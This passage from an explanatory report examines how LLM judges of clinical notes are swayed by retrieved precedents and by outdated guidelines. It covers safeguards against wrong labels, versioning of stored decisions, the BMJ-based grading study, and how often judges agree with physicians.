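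Three people judged 40 of the requests from the written policies, without seeing any precedents, and agreed on a firm answer for 39. On the 19 they would have approved, precedents with facts favoring approval lowered the model's approval rate by 24.6 points (interval 10.5 to 40.4) compared with precedents with facts favoring denial, so the facts clearly moved the model away from the human answer. On the 20 they would have denied, the approval rate fell by 23.3 points (4.2 to 43.3). The groups were small, and the interval for the difference between the two effects runs from about 25 points in one direction to 24 in the other, so the effects could still differ a good deal.

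The researchers offer two explanations. The model may give too much weight to what a request lacks, even when the rules do not make it decisive. Or a run of strong cases may raise the standard it applies. Their experiment can't distinguish between the two. In either case, three thorough notes that doctors accepted could make an adequate fourth note look poor. The precedents in these trials all came from one side, so the results don't establish whether mixing accepted and rejected notes would cancel the effect.

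### Precedents from a different request

In another experiment, the researchers paired each request with near-copies of a different request under the same policy. Changing the labels on these near-copies moved approval by 9.0 points (0.0 to 16.5), compared with 42.7 (31.5 to 53.4) for the request's own near-copies. Labels on less similar cases therefore had much less effect. The facts of the other request's near-copies still moved approval by 22.3 points (9.3 to 34.8), so a search that returns irrelevant cases can do harm even if their labels don't affect the verdict.

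*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found a related pattern in agents that store their own past work. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output.

Whether a large label effect is bad depends on what the judge is supposed to rely on. In the refund study, the judge was supposed to decide by the written rules, so the labels had too much influence. A clinic stores doctors' verdicts because its written rules leave something out, so its judge should follow those verdicts, but only in cases where they apply.

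### Deciding stored cases again

One safeguard against wrong labels is to have a model decide each retrieved case again from its facts, without seeing the stored label, and show the judge the new decision. Yao and colleagues tried this on 34 requests under invented policies. They built a store of 468 cases, reversed some of the labels, and used keyword search to retrieve three cases per request. DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5 then decided the cases again, one at a time in some versions and after a quick screening of all three in others.

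The researchers had decided in advance that the safeguard should remove at least 70 per cent of the shift in decisions caused by reversing a quarter of the labels at random. The four versions removed an estimated 31 to 50 per cent, and each of those reductions could have been due to chance.

That measure also counted mistakes the checking model made itself. A later analysis, which the researchers had not planned, counted only movement in the direction of the reversed labels, in percentage points:

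| What DeepSeek saw | Labels reversed at random | Labels reversed where search would find them |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 18.3 | 40.2 |
| Stored labels, with an instruction to work out each decision again | 10.8 | 39.2 |
| Stored labels, majority of four runs | 17.6 | 43.1 |
| Facts without labels | 2.9 | 16.7 |
| New labels (four versions) | −2.0 to 5.9 | 4.9 to 9.8 |
| No precedents | 7.8 | 18.6 |

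By this measure, deciding the cases again removed most of the damage. A majority vote did not help, because all four runs had the same wrong labels. Telling the model to rework the past decisions barely helped when the wrong labels were on the cases most likely to be retrieved.

The safeguard also changed decisions when every stored label was right. With it, 21.6 to 30.4 per cent of decisions differed from those in an ordinary run, compared with 14.7 per cent when the researchers repeated the ordinary run. The increase was clearly more than chance for only one of the four versions.

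Having a model decide cases again is better suited to refunds than to tacit judgement. If a model could reliably reach the doctor's verdict from the facts, the clinic would hardly need her precedents. A model that missed the significance of jaw pain would replace her correct rejection with its own mistake. Leaving the stored verdict alone and sending her the cases on which the model disagrees would be safer. The builder could also have a model read each stored reason with the verdict hidden and guess the verdict. An acceptance stored with the reason "possible giant cell arteritis, needs treatment the same day" is probably a slip. Nobody has tested either of these checks.

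### How far the refund results apply

The researchers chose requests that DeepSeek found hard, which makes a large effect more likely. On 44 cases that it always denied without precedents, changing the labels moved approval by −0.3 points (−3.6 to 2.7). On 51 that it always approved, the change moved approval by 9.8 points (−0.5 to 22.1). But the precedents in both groups came from another request, and such precedents have a small effect even on close cases, so near-copies might still change a clear verdict.

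The models were also small, and wrong labels may affect stronger models less. Letting DeepSeek reason before it answered cut the label effect on the invented policies from 55.1 to 37.5 points, though it also made the model approve less often overall. One person wrote the public-policy requests and precedents, although the annotators agreed with the labels on all 20 precedents they checked.

Every decision was an approval or a denial, but many judges give scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) lists the score given to a reference answer among the parts of a prompt that can shift a judge's own score. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested the effect of showing a judge an earlier score for the same text. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note that gave an attempt number and a previous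 score, which was random and always below the pass mark. Seven of the eight gave lower scores when they saw the note, by up to 0.71 of a point.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also showed GPT-4.1 a wrong earlier label for messages that people had classified. The model changed 17 of its 167 correct answers to the wrong label. When it was warned to disregard earlier verdicts, its accuracy on these messages no longer fell on average, but a similar warning did not reduce the shift in scores on the one text where they tried it. A search for precedents should therefore leave out earlier drafts of the note under review, along with their verdicts.

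### Binding precedents and wrong ones

In most of the groups that Chen and Zhang studied, people benefited from precedents only when the procedure required them to follow the ones they had selected. But when precedents are binding, a wrongly recorded one counts as much as a correct one. In the headache example, the vote was tied two to two, and the rejections won only on a tie-break. If somebody had recorded the closer rejection as an acceptance, the vote would have been three to one to accept a dangerous note.

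Meta, which owns Facebook, has had this problem on a large scale. It keeps banks of forbidden images, and software automatically removes posts that match them. In *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, examined the case of a cartoon about police violence that a reviewer had put in a bank by mistake. Of the 215 users who appealed against removals, 210 won, yet the image stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case. Meta said that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank. Its systems had also alerted engineers to the successful appeals, but a month later nobody had taken the image out.

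Users noticed that their posts were gone, but if a judge wrongly accepts a note that omits a patient's jaw pain, the patient has no reason to complain until she falls ill.

One compromise is to make past rejections binding on the judge but not past acceptances. When the search returns a rejection for a dangerous omission, the judge must either name a difference that matters or send the note to a doctor. A wrong rejection in the store then takes a few minutes of a doctor's time. A wrong acceptance can still mislead the judge, since the model in the Steam example followed precedents it was free to ignore. No study described here has tried this arrangement.

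### Changing what the judge sees

Builders can run a version of these experiments on their own judge. *The Compliance Trap* (2026), a study of agents with stored memories, paired each run that used a memory with a run of the same task without it. The same design works for precedents: the builder runs the judge on notes that doctors have already judged, changes only the precedents between runs, and makes sure the judge can't retrieve a note as a precedent for itself.

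Each note needs a new conversation. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested 12 models on yes-or-no judgements and found that a conversation full of answers of one kind shifted the next answer by about five percentage points on average. The effect was about twice as large on items the model was unsure about, and five earlier answers had as much effect as fifty.

Suppose a builder tests 100 notes and gets these invented results:

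| What the judge sees | Verdicts that differ from the normal run | Agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|---|
| The usual precedents | – | 88 |
| The same precedents, run again | 4 | 86 |
| Precedents with reversed verdicts | 21 | 69 |
| No precedents | 14 | 78 |
| Precedents from unrelated consultations | 17 | 73 |

The repeat run shows how much the judge's verdicts vary when nothing is changed, and differences in the other runs matter only if they exceed that variation. Reversing the precedents' verdicts changed the judge's verdict on 21 notes, so the judge does use the precedents. They seem to help, since agreement falls by ten notes without them. Unrelated precedents did worse than none, which suggests that the similarity cutoff should be stricter, although a gap of five notes could be chance. The builder should read every note in the reversed run that contained a dangerous omission.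 If the judge accepted any of these notes, the precedents are overriding the rule that such an omission fails the note.

The refund precedents had no written reasons, but a clinic's precedents should have them. If the builder reverses a verdict and leaves the original reason beside it, the two contradict each other, and the judge may follow the reason instead of the verdict. The builder should therefore run the reversal test twice, once with the reasons and once without.

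### Four faults in a store

#### Similar wording, different case

Cases can read alike but differ in the detail that decides them. *LegalSearchLM* (2025), a study of legal case search, gives the example of two defendants who sold fake images or videos. One made a few images and sold them for 20 dollars, while the other made hundreds of videos and earned thousands. The offence is the same, but the first case is a poor guide to the second defendant's sentence.

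*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) defines a distinction as a difference that makes a precedent a weaker guide to a new case. Either the new case lacks a fact that favoured the precedent's winner, or it has a fact favouring the losing side that the precedent lacked. In the headache example, the young woman with the sore scalp is a precedent that meets the first condition, because the older man lacks the long history of migraine that excused the omission in her case.

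To test for this fault, a doctor can write two new cases based on a precedent. One keeps nearly all the words but changes the decisive fact, such as the patient's age. The other describes the same danger in different words. The judge should apply the precedent to the second case but not the first. If the search never returns the precedent for the reworded case, the problem is in the search.

#### New kinds of case

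When the clinics open a maternity service, their store will have no decisions about pregnancy. The builder can simulate this gap by removing every precedent about one condition and running notes on that condition through the judge. The judge should then send those notes to a doctor. If its verdicts are just as confident as before, the builder should find out whether the judge is relying on the rubric or on precedents that do not apply.

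#### One expert's habits

If Dr Bello reviewed most of the stored notes on headaches, the judge will apply her rule, that a note must say when the patient should come back, to every doctor's headache notes. The builder can count how often the search retrieves each doctor's records, then remove one doctor's records at a time and run the test notes again. If removing hers makes the judge accept many notes that lack a follow-up date, the rule came from her records. The clinics can then decide whether they want the judge to apply it.

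A judge can also repeat patterns from its own past verdicts. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes errors that only affect an agent's later behaviour from those it also writes into new records, where they can spread further. Xiong and colleagues tested an agent that answered questions about health records. It was right 16.9 per cent of the time with a fixed memory of 100 records, 13.0 per cent when it stored everything it did, and 38.9 per cent when it stored only answers that matched the known correct one. When a language model filtered what it stored, the agent was right 31.4 per cent of the time. These results support the rule that only verdicts confirmed by experts should be stored.

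#### Superseded decisions

In 2006 and 2007, panels of the Czech Constitutional Court disagreed on whether suspects who refuse to give a DNA sample are protected from fines. The court settled the question in 2010 with a unified position. *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels* (2025) uses these rulings to show how untidy a collection of decisions can be. A search by subject could return the earlier rulings along with the 2010 position, because they all address the same question.

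A model can still follow an outdated decision when the new one is retrieved with it. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and a question, and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. Both models answered all 74 questions correctly when the set held the current statement and three unrelated ones. Swapping one unrelated statement for an outdated one cut accuracy to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the models gave the outdated answer. Both models are small, and the outdated statements often matched common knowledge while the current ones were made up. An old medical guideline may have the same advantage, since it could have appeared many times in a model's training data.

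*STALE* (2026), a test of assistants with long-term memory, likewise found that models could recognise a memory as outdated and still not apply the update. A builder also should not rely on the judge to work out which decisions no longer hold. Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, gave five models the full text of US Supreme Court opinions that explicitly overruled earlier cases. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, correctly named all the overruled cases for 73 per cent of the opinions. These were 2025 models and the opinions were very long, but a clinic can avoid relying on the judge for this by recording each precedent's status itself.

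The test is to give the judge an old decision and the decision that replaced it, then repeat the run with an unrelated case in place of the old decision. If the verdicts differ, the judge is still using the old decision.

### Dating and withdrawing entries

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a product that uses a fixed rule to retire an old fact as soon as a newer one contradicts it. By the vendor's own figures, ordinary retrieval gave the outdated answer 15 to 40 per cent of the time and the product almost never did. The rule works for facts with a single current value, such as a customer's address. A new decision about one patient rarely contradicts an old one so directly, so somebody has to judge which precedents it affects.

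The following rules would suit a clinic:

- *Record what the decision relied on.* Besides its date, each precedent should name the guideline or policy behind it, with the version, and say whether the precedent is current, suspended or withdrawn.
- *Suspend first and review afterwards.* When a guideline changes, the program should stop retrieving every precedent that relied on the old version until a doctor has decided those cases again.
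- *Count reversals.* The builder should log which precedents the judge saw for each verdict. If doctors overturn two verdicts that followed the same precedent, the program should suspend it.
- *Set a deadline for the review.* Somebody has to be responsible for it, since the alert about the Colombian cartoon reached engineers and nothing happened.
- *Keep withdrawn records out of the search but available to auditors.* An auditor may need to know why the judge accepted a note last year. *PACMI* (2026), a method for clearing outdated memories, makes a similar distinction in its scoring, where using an old record as history is not an error but presenting it as current is.

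Meta adopted some rules of this kind after the Board's decision. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta says it expects more teams to use an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an image after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review it again. For some established banks, teams pull out images with many appeals within 48 hours. Meta declined to publish its banks' error rates in the form the Board had asked for.

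Age alone is a poor reason to withdraw a precedent. A rejection for leaving out an allergy is still sound after five years, while a decision about a drug dose may be wrong within a month. Lack of use is also a poor reason. Xiong and colleagues recommend deleting records based on how often the agent has recently retrieved them and how useful they proved. They found that combining selective adding and deleting raised performance by an average of 10 percentage points over keeping everything. But a clinic may go a year without retrieving its only precedent for a rare emergency, which is the one it most needs to keep. A clinic should get a doctor's approval before deleting any precedent that records a dangerous error.

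## Keeping the judge's reference material up to date

A clinic can suspend the precedents that relied on an old guideline only if somebody notices that the guideline has changed. Similarly, publishers revise the judge's reference material on their own timetable, so somebody has to notice each revision and work out whether it changes what counts as an acceptable output.

Google Research has described how to do this on a large scale in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a grading standard from BMJ Best Practice, a handbook that doctors consult while they work. The handbook has an article, called a monograph, for each condition, and the publisher updates these as evidence changes. Some have both a US and an international edition. Google paid for the study and BMJ collaborated on it.

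### From a handbook to a grading standard

The systems under test received a description of an invented patient and wrote a plan covering possible diagnoses, tests and treatment. The standard for grading these plans came from the handbook in four steps:

1. *Extraction.* A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, turns each monograph into structured records of diagnoses, tests, complications and treatments. Treatments form a decision tree in which each branch states the patients it applies to. "Drug A or drug B" becomes two options at one point in the tree, while "drug A, then drug B if that fails" becomes a further branch.
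2. *Checking.* Fixed rules catch structural faults, such as a branch that ends without a treatment. The model then compares the record with the monograph and corrects any errors. A drug, dose or test that is missing from the monograph counts as an error even if it is medically correct.
3. *Writing cases.* For each item or path through the tree, the model writes two to four patients, some typical and some borderline, along with the answer the monograph supports. Further checks confirm that the patient's details lead to that branch and no other.
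4. *Grading.* A judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, compares each plan with the supported answer and scores it from 1 to 4.

A plan scores 4 if it matches the recommendation or offers an equally suitable alternative, and 3 if it is safe but not ideal, for example because it omits routine monitoring. A plan with a clinically significant omission but no immediate risk of severe harm scores 2. A plan with an unsafe dose, a forbidden treatment or a missed sign of a life-threatening illness scores 1. The judge checks for the most serious faults first, so strengths elsewhere can't offset a dangerous error, whereas in a weighted sum they could. Only plans that score 4 count as adherent.

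The researchers applied this to 436 monographs, 354 from the US edition and 82 from the international one. The US monographs produced 32,621 cases, of which 3,200 formed the main test. No specialist reviewed the cases one by one, and the researchers found occasional faults, such as cases that left the clinical setting unclear. A similar project suggests that this kind of extraction can be accurate. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines. The 56 clinicians who evaluated the work found nearly all the extracted information correct.

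### Comparing two editions

Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the US monographs of December 2025 with those of September 2026. The publisher had revised 283 of them. Gemini 3.8 Flash listed differences that could affect care, such as a new first-choice drug or a different threshold for treatment. It ignored rewording, renumbered references and alternative names for the same drug, such as acetaminophen and paracetamol. In a second pass, it kept a difference only if a clinician following the new text would make a different decision. It also rejected apparent changes that already appeared elsewhere in the old text.

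Only 140 of the 283 revised monographs had changes that passed these checks, and they produced 630 cases. A clinic that suspended its precedents whenever a guideline's version number changed would therefore suspend many that were still sound. The paper doesn't report how many real changes the comparison missed, so a clinic copying the method should have a doctor read a few pairs of editions in full.

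One of the changes concerned mildly raised blood pressure, between 130 and 139 over 80 to 89, which American doctors call stage 1 hypertension. In 2025, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association changed both the calculator for estimating a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and the risk at which doctors should prescribe medication. In simplified form, the criterion for a treatment plan changes like this:

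| | Old text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Pooled Cohort Equations | PREVENT |
| Start medication at a risk of | 10% or more | 7.5% or more |
| Plan for a man of 57 with a risk of 8.1% (old calculator) or 8.4% (new) | Lifestyle changes alone | Medication and lifestyle changes |
| Plan that fails | Starts medication now | Puts off medication |

The man's risk falls between the two thresholds because the researchers instructed the model to write cases there. A patient with a risk of 5 per cent would get lifestyle advice under either text, and one with a risk of 12 per cent would get medication. A judge using the old text would grade both cases correctly, so testing it on a random sample of patients might not reveal that the text was out of date.

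A judge of clinical notes would apply the new rule differently, because the note has to record what the doctor and patient decided. If the man refuses medication, a note that says so is correct. The judge uses the guideline to help decide which facts the note must keep. Under the old threshold, the next doctor could tell from "risk below 10 per cent" that the man didn't need medication, but under the new one that phrase isn't enough to tell whether he qualifies for it.

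### How much a current reference helps

Bergamaschi and colleagues tested seven Gemini models on the 630 cases. They also wrote 731 pairs of cases on which the US and international editions disagree. One patient is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 4.5 per cent. The US edition recommends a statin for nearly everyone her age with diabetes. The international edition follows British guidance and doesn't routinely recommend one when the risk is below 10 per cent.

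The table shows the average share of adherent plans. Several of the figures come from adding the published differences to the published averages.

| What the model had | Recently changed US guidance | Regional cases, US patient | Regional cases, international patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference | 70.9% | 69.2% | 58.1% |
| Web search | 75.5% | 68.8% | 62.3% |
| The right edition | 85.9% | 82.4% | 77.0% |
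| The wrong edition | Below 70.9% | Below 69.2% | Below 58.1% |

The right edition of the handbook raised adherence to recently changed guidance by 15.0 points, compared with 4.6 for web search. This comparison favours the handbook, because the correct answers came from the same text that the models received. The result shows that models mostly follow a reference they are given, which is what a builder wants if the clinic has chosen that reference as its authority. But the models also followed an outdated edition, and all seven did worse with it than with no reference, so a builder who can't keep a document current may do better to remove it.

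Without a reference, the models did 11.1 points worse on international patients than on American ones. They sometimes used local terms, such as NHS pathways or the emergency number 999, while applying criteria more typical of the US. A reviewer who checked only whether a plan sounded British could miss this. With the matching edition, the gap narrowed to 5.4 points. The test covered only two editions from one publisher, and both mainly reflect medicine in rich countries. A clinic that lacks certain tests or drugs would need its own reference.

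### The right document and the right part of it

Models did better with the relevant part of a monograph than with all of it. On the main test, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote adherent plans for 83.1 per cent of cases without a reference, 92.4 per cent with the full monograph and 96.2 per cent with only the relevant section in structured form. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, scored 71.6, 77.5 and 86.1 per cent under the same three conditions.

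The full monograph contains rules for many kinds of patient, and the model can apply the wrong one. One patient had back pain from a compressed nerve and weakness when pushing the foot down, which calls for an immediate scan. The model ordered the scan in most runs when given only a section, but usually delayed it when given the full monograph, because it applied the rule for uncomplicated back pain that has lasted less than six weeks. However, a section can leave out something important. In a case about testing for Crohn's disease, the model given only the section on tests ordered the right ones but missed the antibiotics, which were in the section on treatment.

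In these trials, the researchers chose the document. When Gemini 3.8 Flash had to choose up to five monographs from a list of 354 titles, adherence fell to 88.9 per cent with full texts and 91.3 per cent with sections. It picked the right monograph in 97.3 per cent of the treatment cases, where the condition was usually known or suspected, but in only 56.1 per cent of the cases where the diagnosis was still uncertain. Letting it choose more monographs made it more likely to include the right one, but beyond three, the irrelevant ones largely cancelled the benefit.

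As with precedents, the judge needs to search for guidance using the transcript as well as the note. A search using only the headache note would probably return guidance on tension headache and miss the guidance on giant cell arteritis. A builder can test the search on transcripts whose notes give the wrong diagnosis, and count how often it returns guidance for the correct diagnosis.

### What models remember of older medicine

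A judge without a current reference has to rely on what its model learnt in training, and part of that is out of date. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested eight language models on 512 medical questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, had changed its verdict. For example, in 2011 Cochrane found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, and in 2019 it concluded that the drugs may help a little. The models gave the outdated verdict in 32.0 to 40.6 per cent of their answers, though some of these may have been wrong guesses rather than old knowledge, because there were only three possible verdicts. All eight models date from January 2025 or earlier.

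*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 721 multiple-choice questions written from successive versions of guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7 per cent of the time and the outdated one 15.1 per cent. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ends. The researchers suggest that older recommendations appear more often in the training text because people have had longer to cite them. If so, a judge may be unreliable even on guidance published well before its training ended. Giving models search tools had effects on accuracy ranging from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 14.1.

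The models were much worse at recalling what an earlier guideline had recommended, with only about a quarter to a half of their accuracy on current guidelines. This matters to an auditor checking whether a note met last year's standard. The clinic should keep old editions on file and give the judge the one that applied when the note was written, since the model probably won't recall it.

Models can still make mistakes when they are given the new text. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 guideline revisions, giving them the old recommendation together with evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0 per cent of its answers and was clinically correct in 91.6 per cent, but only 77.9 per cent of its answers included everything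 the revision required. The rest had faults such as leaving out a condition or giving the advice with the wrong degree of certainty.

Two clinicians reviewed 300 answers from a small model, Qwen3-4B, and found 144 incomplete, but only 61 of those were clinically incorrect. The model was more likely to keep outdated content when a revision adjusted an existing recommendation than when it added a new one. Outdated content appeared in 10.7 per cent of answers about changes in the strength or certainty of a recommendation, compared with 3.0 per cent for additions. An instruction to prioritise the revised evidence cut outdated content from 5.9 to 4.3 per cent of all answers, but had no clear effect on how many were complete. Small changes to existing rules therefore deserve more test cases than their size suggests.

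### Models that answer and models that judge

Most of this evidence comes from models that answered questions or wrote plans. Judging may be easier, because the judge is given both the output and the reference and only needs to compare them. But a judge can also reject a correct output because it disagrees with an outdated reference, which is an error that an answering model can't make.

*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) comes close to showing this with a fixed answer key. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on current American cancer guidelines and tested it on an older set of questions. Experts found that 92.2 per cent of the answers on liver cancer still matched current guidance, but only 43.8 per cent of those on lung cancer did. The guideline for the main form of lung cancer goes through four to six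 versions a year.

| Test | Before training | After the best training method |
|---|---|---|
| Liver cancer, old key | 63.1% | 82.1% |
| Lung cancer, old key | 32.7% | 23.2% |
| Lung cancer, new test with current answers | 44.8% | 58.4% |

The training improved the model's knowledge of lung cancer, but all eight update methods the researchers tried lowered its score on the old answer key. A clinic would see the same pattern if it installed a better note-writing system but its judge still used last year's guideline. A sudden fall in scores on a single topic is therefore a reason to check the reference before blaming the system.

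Tan and colleagues had a language model judge other models' replies against the relevant recommendation. Its verdicts matched clinicians' with a kappa of 0.62 to 0.84, depending on the task, which suggests that a judge can apply a recommendation fairly well once it has the right one. Zeng and colleagues graded models' answers with GPT-5 and regraded one model's answers with GPT-5.6 Sol. The two graders agreed on 88.5 per cent of verdicts about whether an answer was complete, a kappa of 0.76. Both could be relying on the same outdated information, so their agreement is little evidence that either was right.

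None of these studies gave one judge two editions of a guideline and measured how its verdicts changed. A builder can do this with the man of 57 and two short plans:

| What the judge has | Plan with lifestyle changes alone | Plan that adds medication |
|---|---|---|
| Old edition | Should pass | Should fail |
| New edition | Should fail | Should pass |
| Both editions, with dates | Should fail | Should pass |
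| No reference | Shows what the model believes | Shows what the model believes |

If the judge gives the same verdicts with the old edition as with the new one, it is relying on its own knowledge. It will probably ignore the next revision too, even if its knowledge happens to be right for now. If the judge makes mistakes only when it has both editions, the search has to exclude the old one. Each important change needs several such test cases, since the judge could get one right by chance.

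### How well the grader agreed with physicians

Bergamaschi and colleagues report that their judge gave the same score as physicians to 178 of 200 plans written by an AI system (89.0 per cent). They had adjusted the judge's instructions to match the physicians' scores on the same plans, so the figure doesn't show how well the judge would match physicians on new ones. The physicians also scored each plan by confirming or correcting the score from an earlier version of the judge, which may have pulled their scores towards the judge's.

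The plans were also mostly good. Physicians gave 158 of them the top score of 4, so a judge that gave every plan a 4 would have agreed with them on 79 per cent. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.67. Physicians found some fault in the other 42 plans, and the judge gave 13 of those a 4, including three of the 15 with a clinically significant fault. The judge caught the only plan with a fault in the most serious category, but one case can't show how reliably it would catch other faults that serious.

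Some of the judge's instructions are so specific that they look like corrections for single cases, such as the one mentioning an oral antihistamine for itching. The same risk of overfitting came up when dietitians revised their criteria after reading three answers. The researchers acknowledge that the judge needs validation on independent plans, including more with severe errors and some written by physicians.

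### Missing care or concise notes?

Nine primary care physicians, with access to ordinary references but not AI, also wrote plans for the 200 cases, and the judge rated only 50.5 per cent of the plans adherent. After the physicians read an AI system's plan and revised their own, adherence rose to 70.0 per cent. The low initial rate could mean that the physicians left out necessary care, or that the standard penalises the way they write.

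The choice of cases explains part of the shortfall. More than half involved hospital or specialist care, and the physicians' adherence was 30 per cent on specialist cases, compared with 61 per cent on cases suited to their own clinics. Even for ordinary clinic patients, about four in ten plans fell short of the standard.

Some omissions were real. One patient had been coughing for four weeks, sometimes with blood, and had night sweats and weight loss. The physician listed tuberculosis fourth among the possible diagnoses and ordered a CT scan but no sputum test. The plan also didn't tell the patient to wear a mask, although he used public transport every day. No reader could assume the physician had meant to include these steps.

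Another case is more doubtful. For a woman with signs of an underactive thyroid, the physician ordered a test of thyroid-stimulating hormone, "thyroid studies", and antibody tests, and planned to wait for the results before treating her. The judge gave this plan a 3 because it didn't name free thyroxine, a second hormone test. A colleague might well have taken "thyroid studies" to include it. The AI system's plan also scored 3. It named the test but started the woman on hormone treatment before any results were back. The physician rejected the early treatment and added the missing test, which raised the plan's score to 4.

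Wordiness alone doesn't seem to affect the judge much. When the researchers made the AI plans shorter or longer without changing the actions in them, the scores stayed the same for 96 to 97 per cent of them. But a plan that lists more actions has more chances to match the standard. A physician may spread tests over several visits, or skip one that is unlikely to help, while a language model can list every test in the textbook. The researchers note that their method may reward such completeness. Some of the rise to 70.0 per cent may therefore reflect fuller documentation rather than better care.

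The published results don't show how many of the missing items fall under each explanation. Only 2.0 per cent of the physicians' plans contained an error in the most serious category, which suggests that most were incomplete rather than dangerous. To find out, a builder could show each physician the items the judge marked as missing and ask whether she forgot them, took them for granted, planned them for later or disagreed with them. Another physician should check the answers, since people may not like to admit forgetting something. Only the forgotten items clearly count against the plan. If physicians often say they took an item for granted, the builder should tell the judge to accept plans that leave it unstated.

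Doctors can also have good reasons to depart from a guideline. In Fox's example, the doctor and patient agreed to postpone tests. A judge that checked an accurate note only against a guideline might fail it for leaving the tests out. A similar problem arises when a patient has several illnesses, because the recommended treatment for one can make another worse. When a note gives a reason for departing from the guideline, the judge should assess that reason, or pass the note to a doctor if it can't.

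### Where a reference stops

Even a well-maintained handbook lags behind its sources. The new advice on blood pressure dates from 2025, but the researchers' comparison treats it as a change made after the December 2025 copy. Until the handbook caught up, a judge that relied on it would mark down doctors who had already adopted the new threshold. Local practice may also change before any guideline does. A builder can look for outdated passages by counting how often doctors overturn verdicts that cite them. If several doctors reject the same rule for the same reason, somebody should check for a newer source.

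Authorities can also disagree even when all are up to date, as the two editions do about the woman with diabetes. The judge shouldn't choose between them on its own or average them. The clinic has to decide which authority applies to which patients and store that decision with the document's version and date. If the clinic accepts both positions, the criterion should include both. The builder should also attach the source to each criterion rather than rely on the judge to name it. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, models identified the content of a recommendation in 71.1 to 89.6 per cent of conversations but gave the right guideline title in only 3.6 to 29.7 per cent.

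A reference also contains only what its authors wrote down. The BMJ monographs list recommended tests and treatments, but didn't give the judge enough guidance on which omissions matter. Bergamaschi and colleagues added pages of instructions so that the judge's scores would match the physicians'. Under these instructions, for example, the judge should penalise a plan that leaves out a safety test before a risky drug, but not one that leaves out routine vitamins, or a test for a rare condition when the main tests are in place.

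These instructions contain part of the physicians' tacit judgement, which they could state more easily after seeing particular plans and scores. A clinic that gives its judge a guideline will probably need to collect instructions from its own doctors in the same way. When the guideline changes, the clinic should check those instructions too, because a test that was safe to leave out under the old edition may be essential under the new one.

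## Checking the judge against experts who disagree with one another

Once the judge has a rubric, precedents and current guidelines, the builder tests it by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts on the same outputs. In the invented review of 60 notes, the three doctors agreed on only 14 of the 20 notes they all read. No judge can agree with all three about the other six, so the judge's score depends partly on whose verdicts the builder uses and how they are combined.

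### How often experts agree

Physicians often disagree even when they apply the same written criterion to the same answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 verdicts from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with criteria written by clinicians. Usually two physicians decided whether an AI model's answer met a criterion, and they gave different verdicts in 22.5 per cent of 29,511 cases. They would often have agreed by chance, because they marked 77 per cent of criteria as met. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36 when calculated from these two figures.

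Law exam markers also disagree. In *GPBAM*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) cite work in which many markers graded the same answers. On a scale from 0 to 18, the lowest and highest marks for an answer were 6.47 points apart on average.

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a set of professional tasks from 44 occupations, experts compared work by AI models with work by people in the same occupation. The experts agreed with one another 70.8 per cent of the time, and an automatic grader agreed with them 65.7 per cent of the time. If each side won equally often, graders who tossed a coin would agree about half the time. The five-point gap between the grader and the experts would then be about a quarter of the experts' margin over chance.

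Human raters can also agree almost perfectly. In *MKA* (2026), another test of AI models on professional tasks, they agreed on 99.8 per cent of pass-or-fail verdicts, and the automatic rater agreed with them on 96.2 per cent. These raters checked separate criteria, whereas the GDPval experts chose which of two pieces of work was better overall. A builder can often raise agreement by asking narrower questions, but the judge may still miss the jaw pain if no question covers it.

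### What counts as good agreement

A judge can agree with experts as often as they agree with one another and still make many clear mistakes. Developers often defend a judge by showing this level of agreement. HealthBench physicians agreed with one another 77.5 per cent of the time. Suppose exactly two physicians had assessed every case. When they disagreed, any verdict would match one of them. A judge that matched both whenever they agreed would therefore agree with individual physicians about 89 per cent of the time (77.5 plus half of 22.5). A judge that agreed with them only 77.5 per cent of the time would have contradicted both physicians in about one in seven of the cases where they agreed.

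The builder should report unanimous and disputed cases separately, as Borgohain and Mariathas also suggest. If the judge contradicts unanimous experts, it has probably made a mistake, but the builder can't learn much about the judge from a disputed case until somebody finds out why the experts differed.

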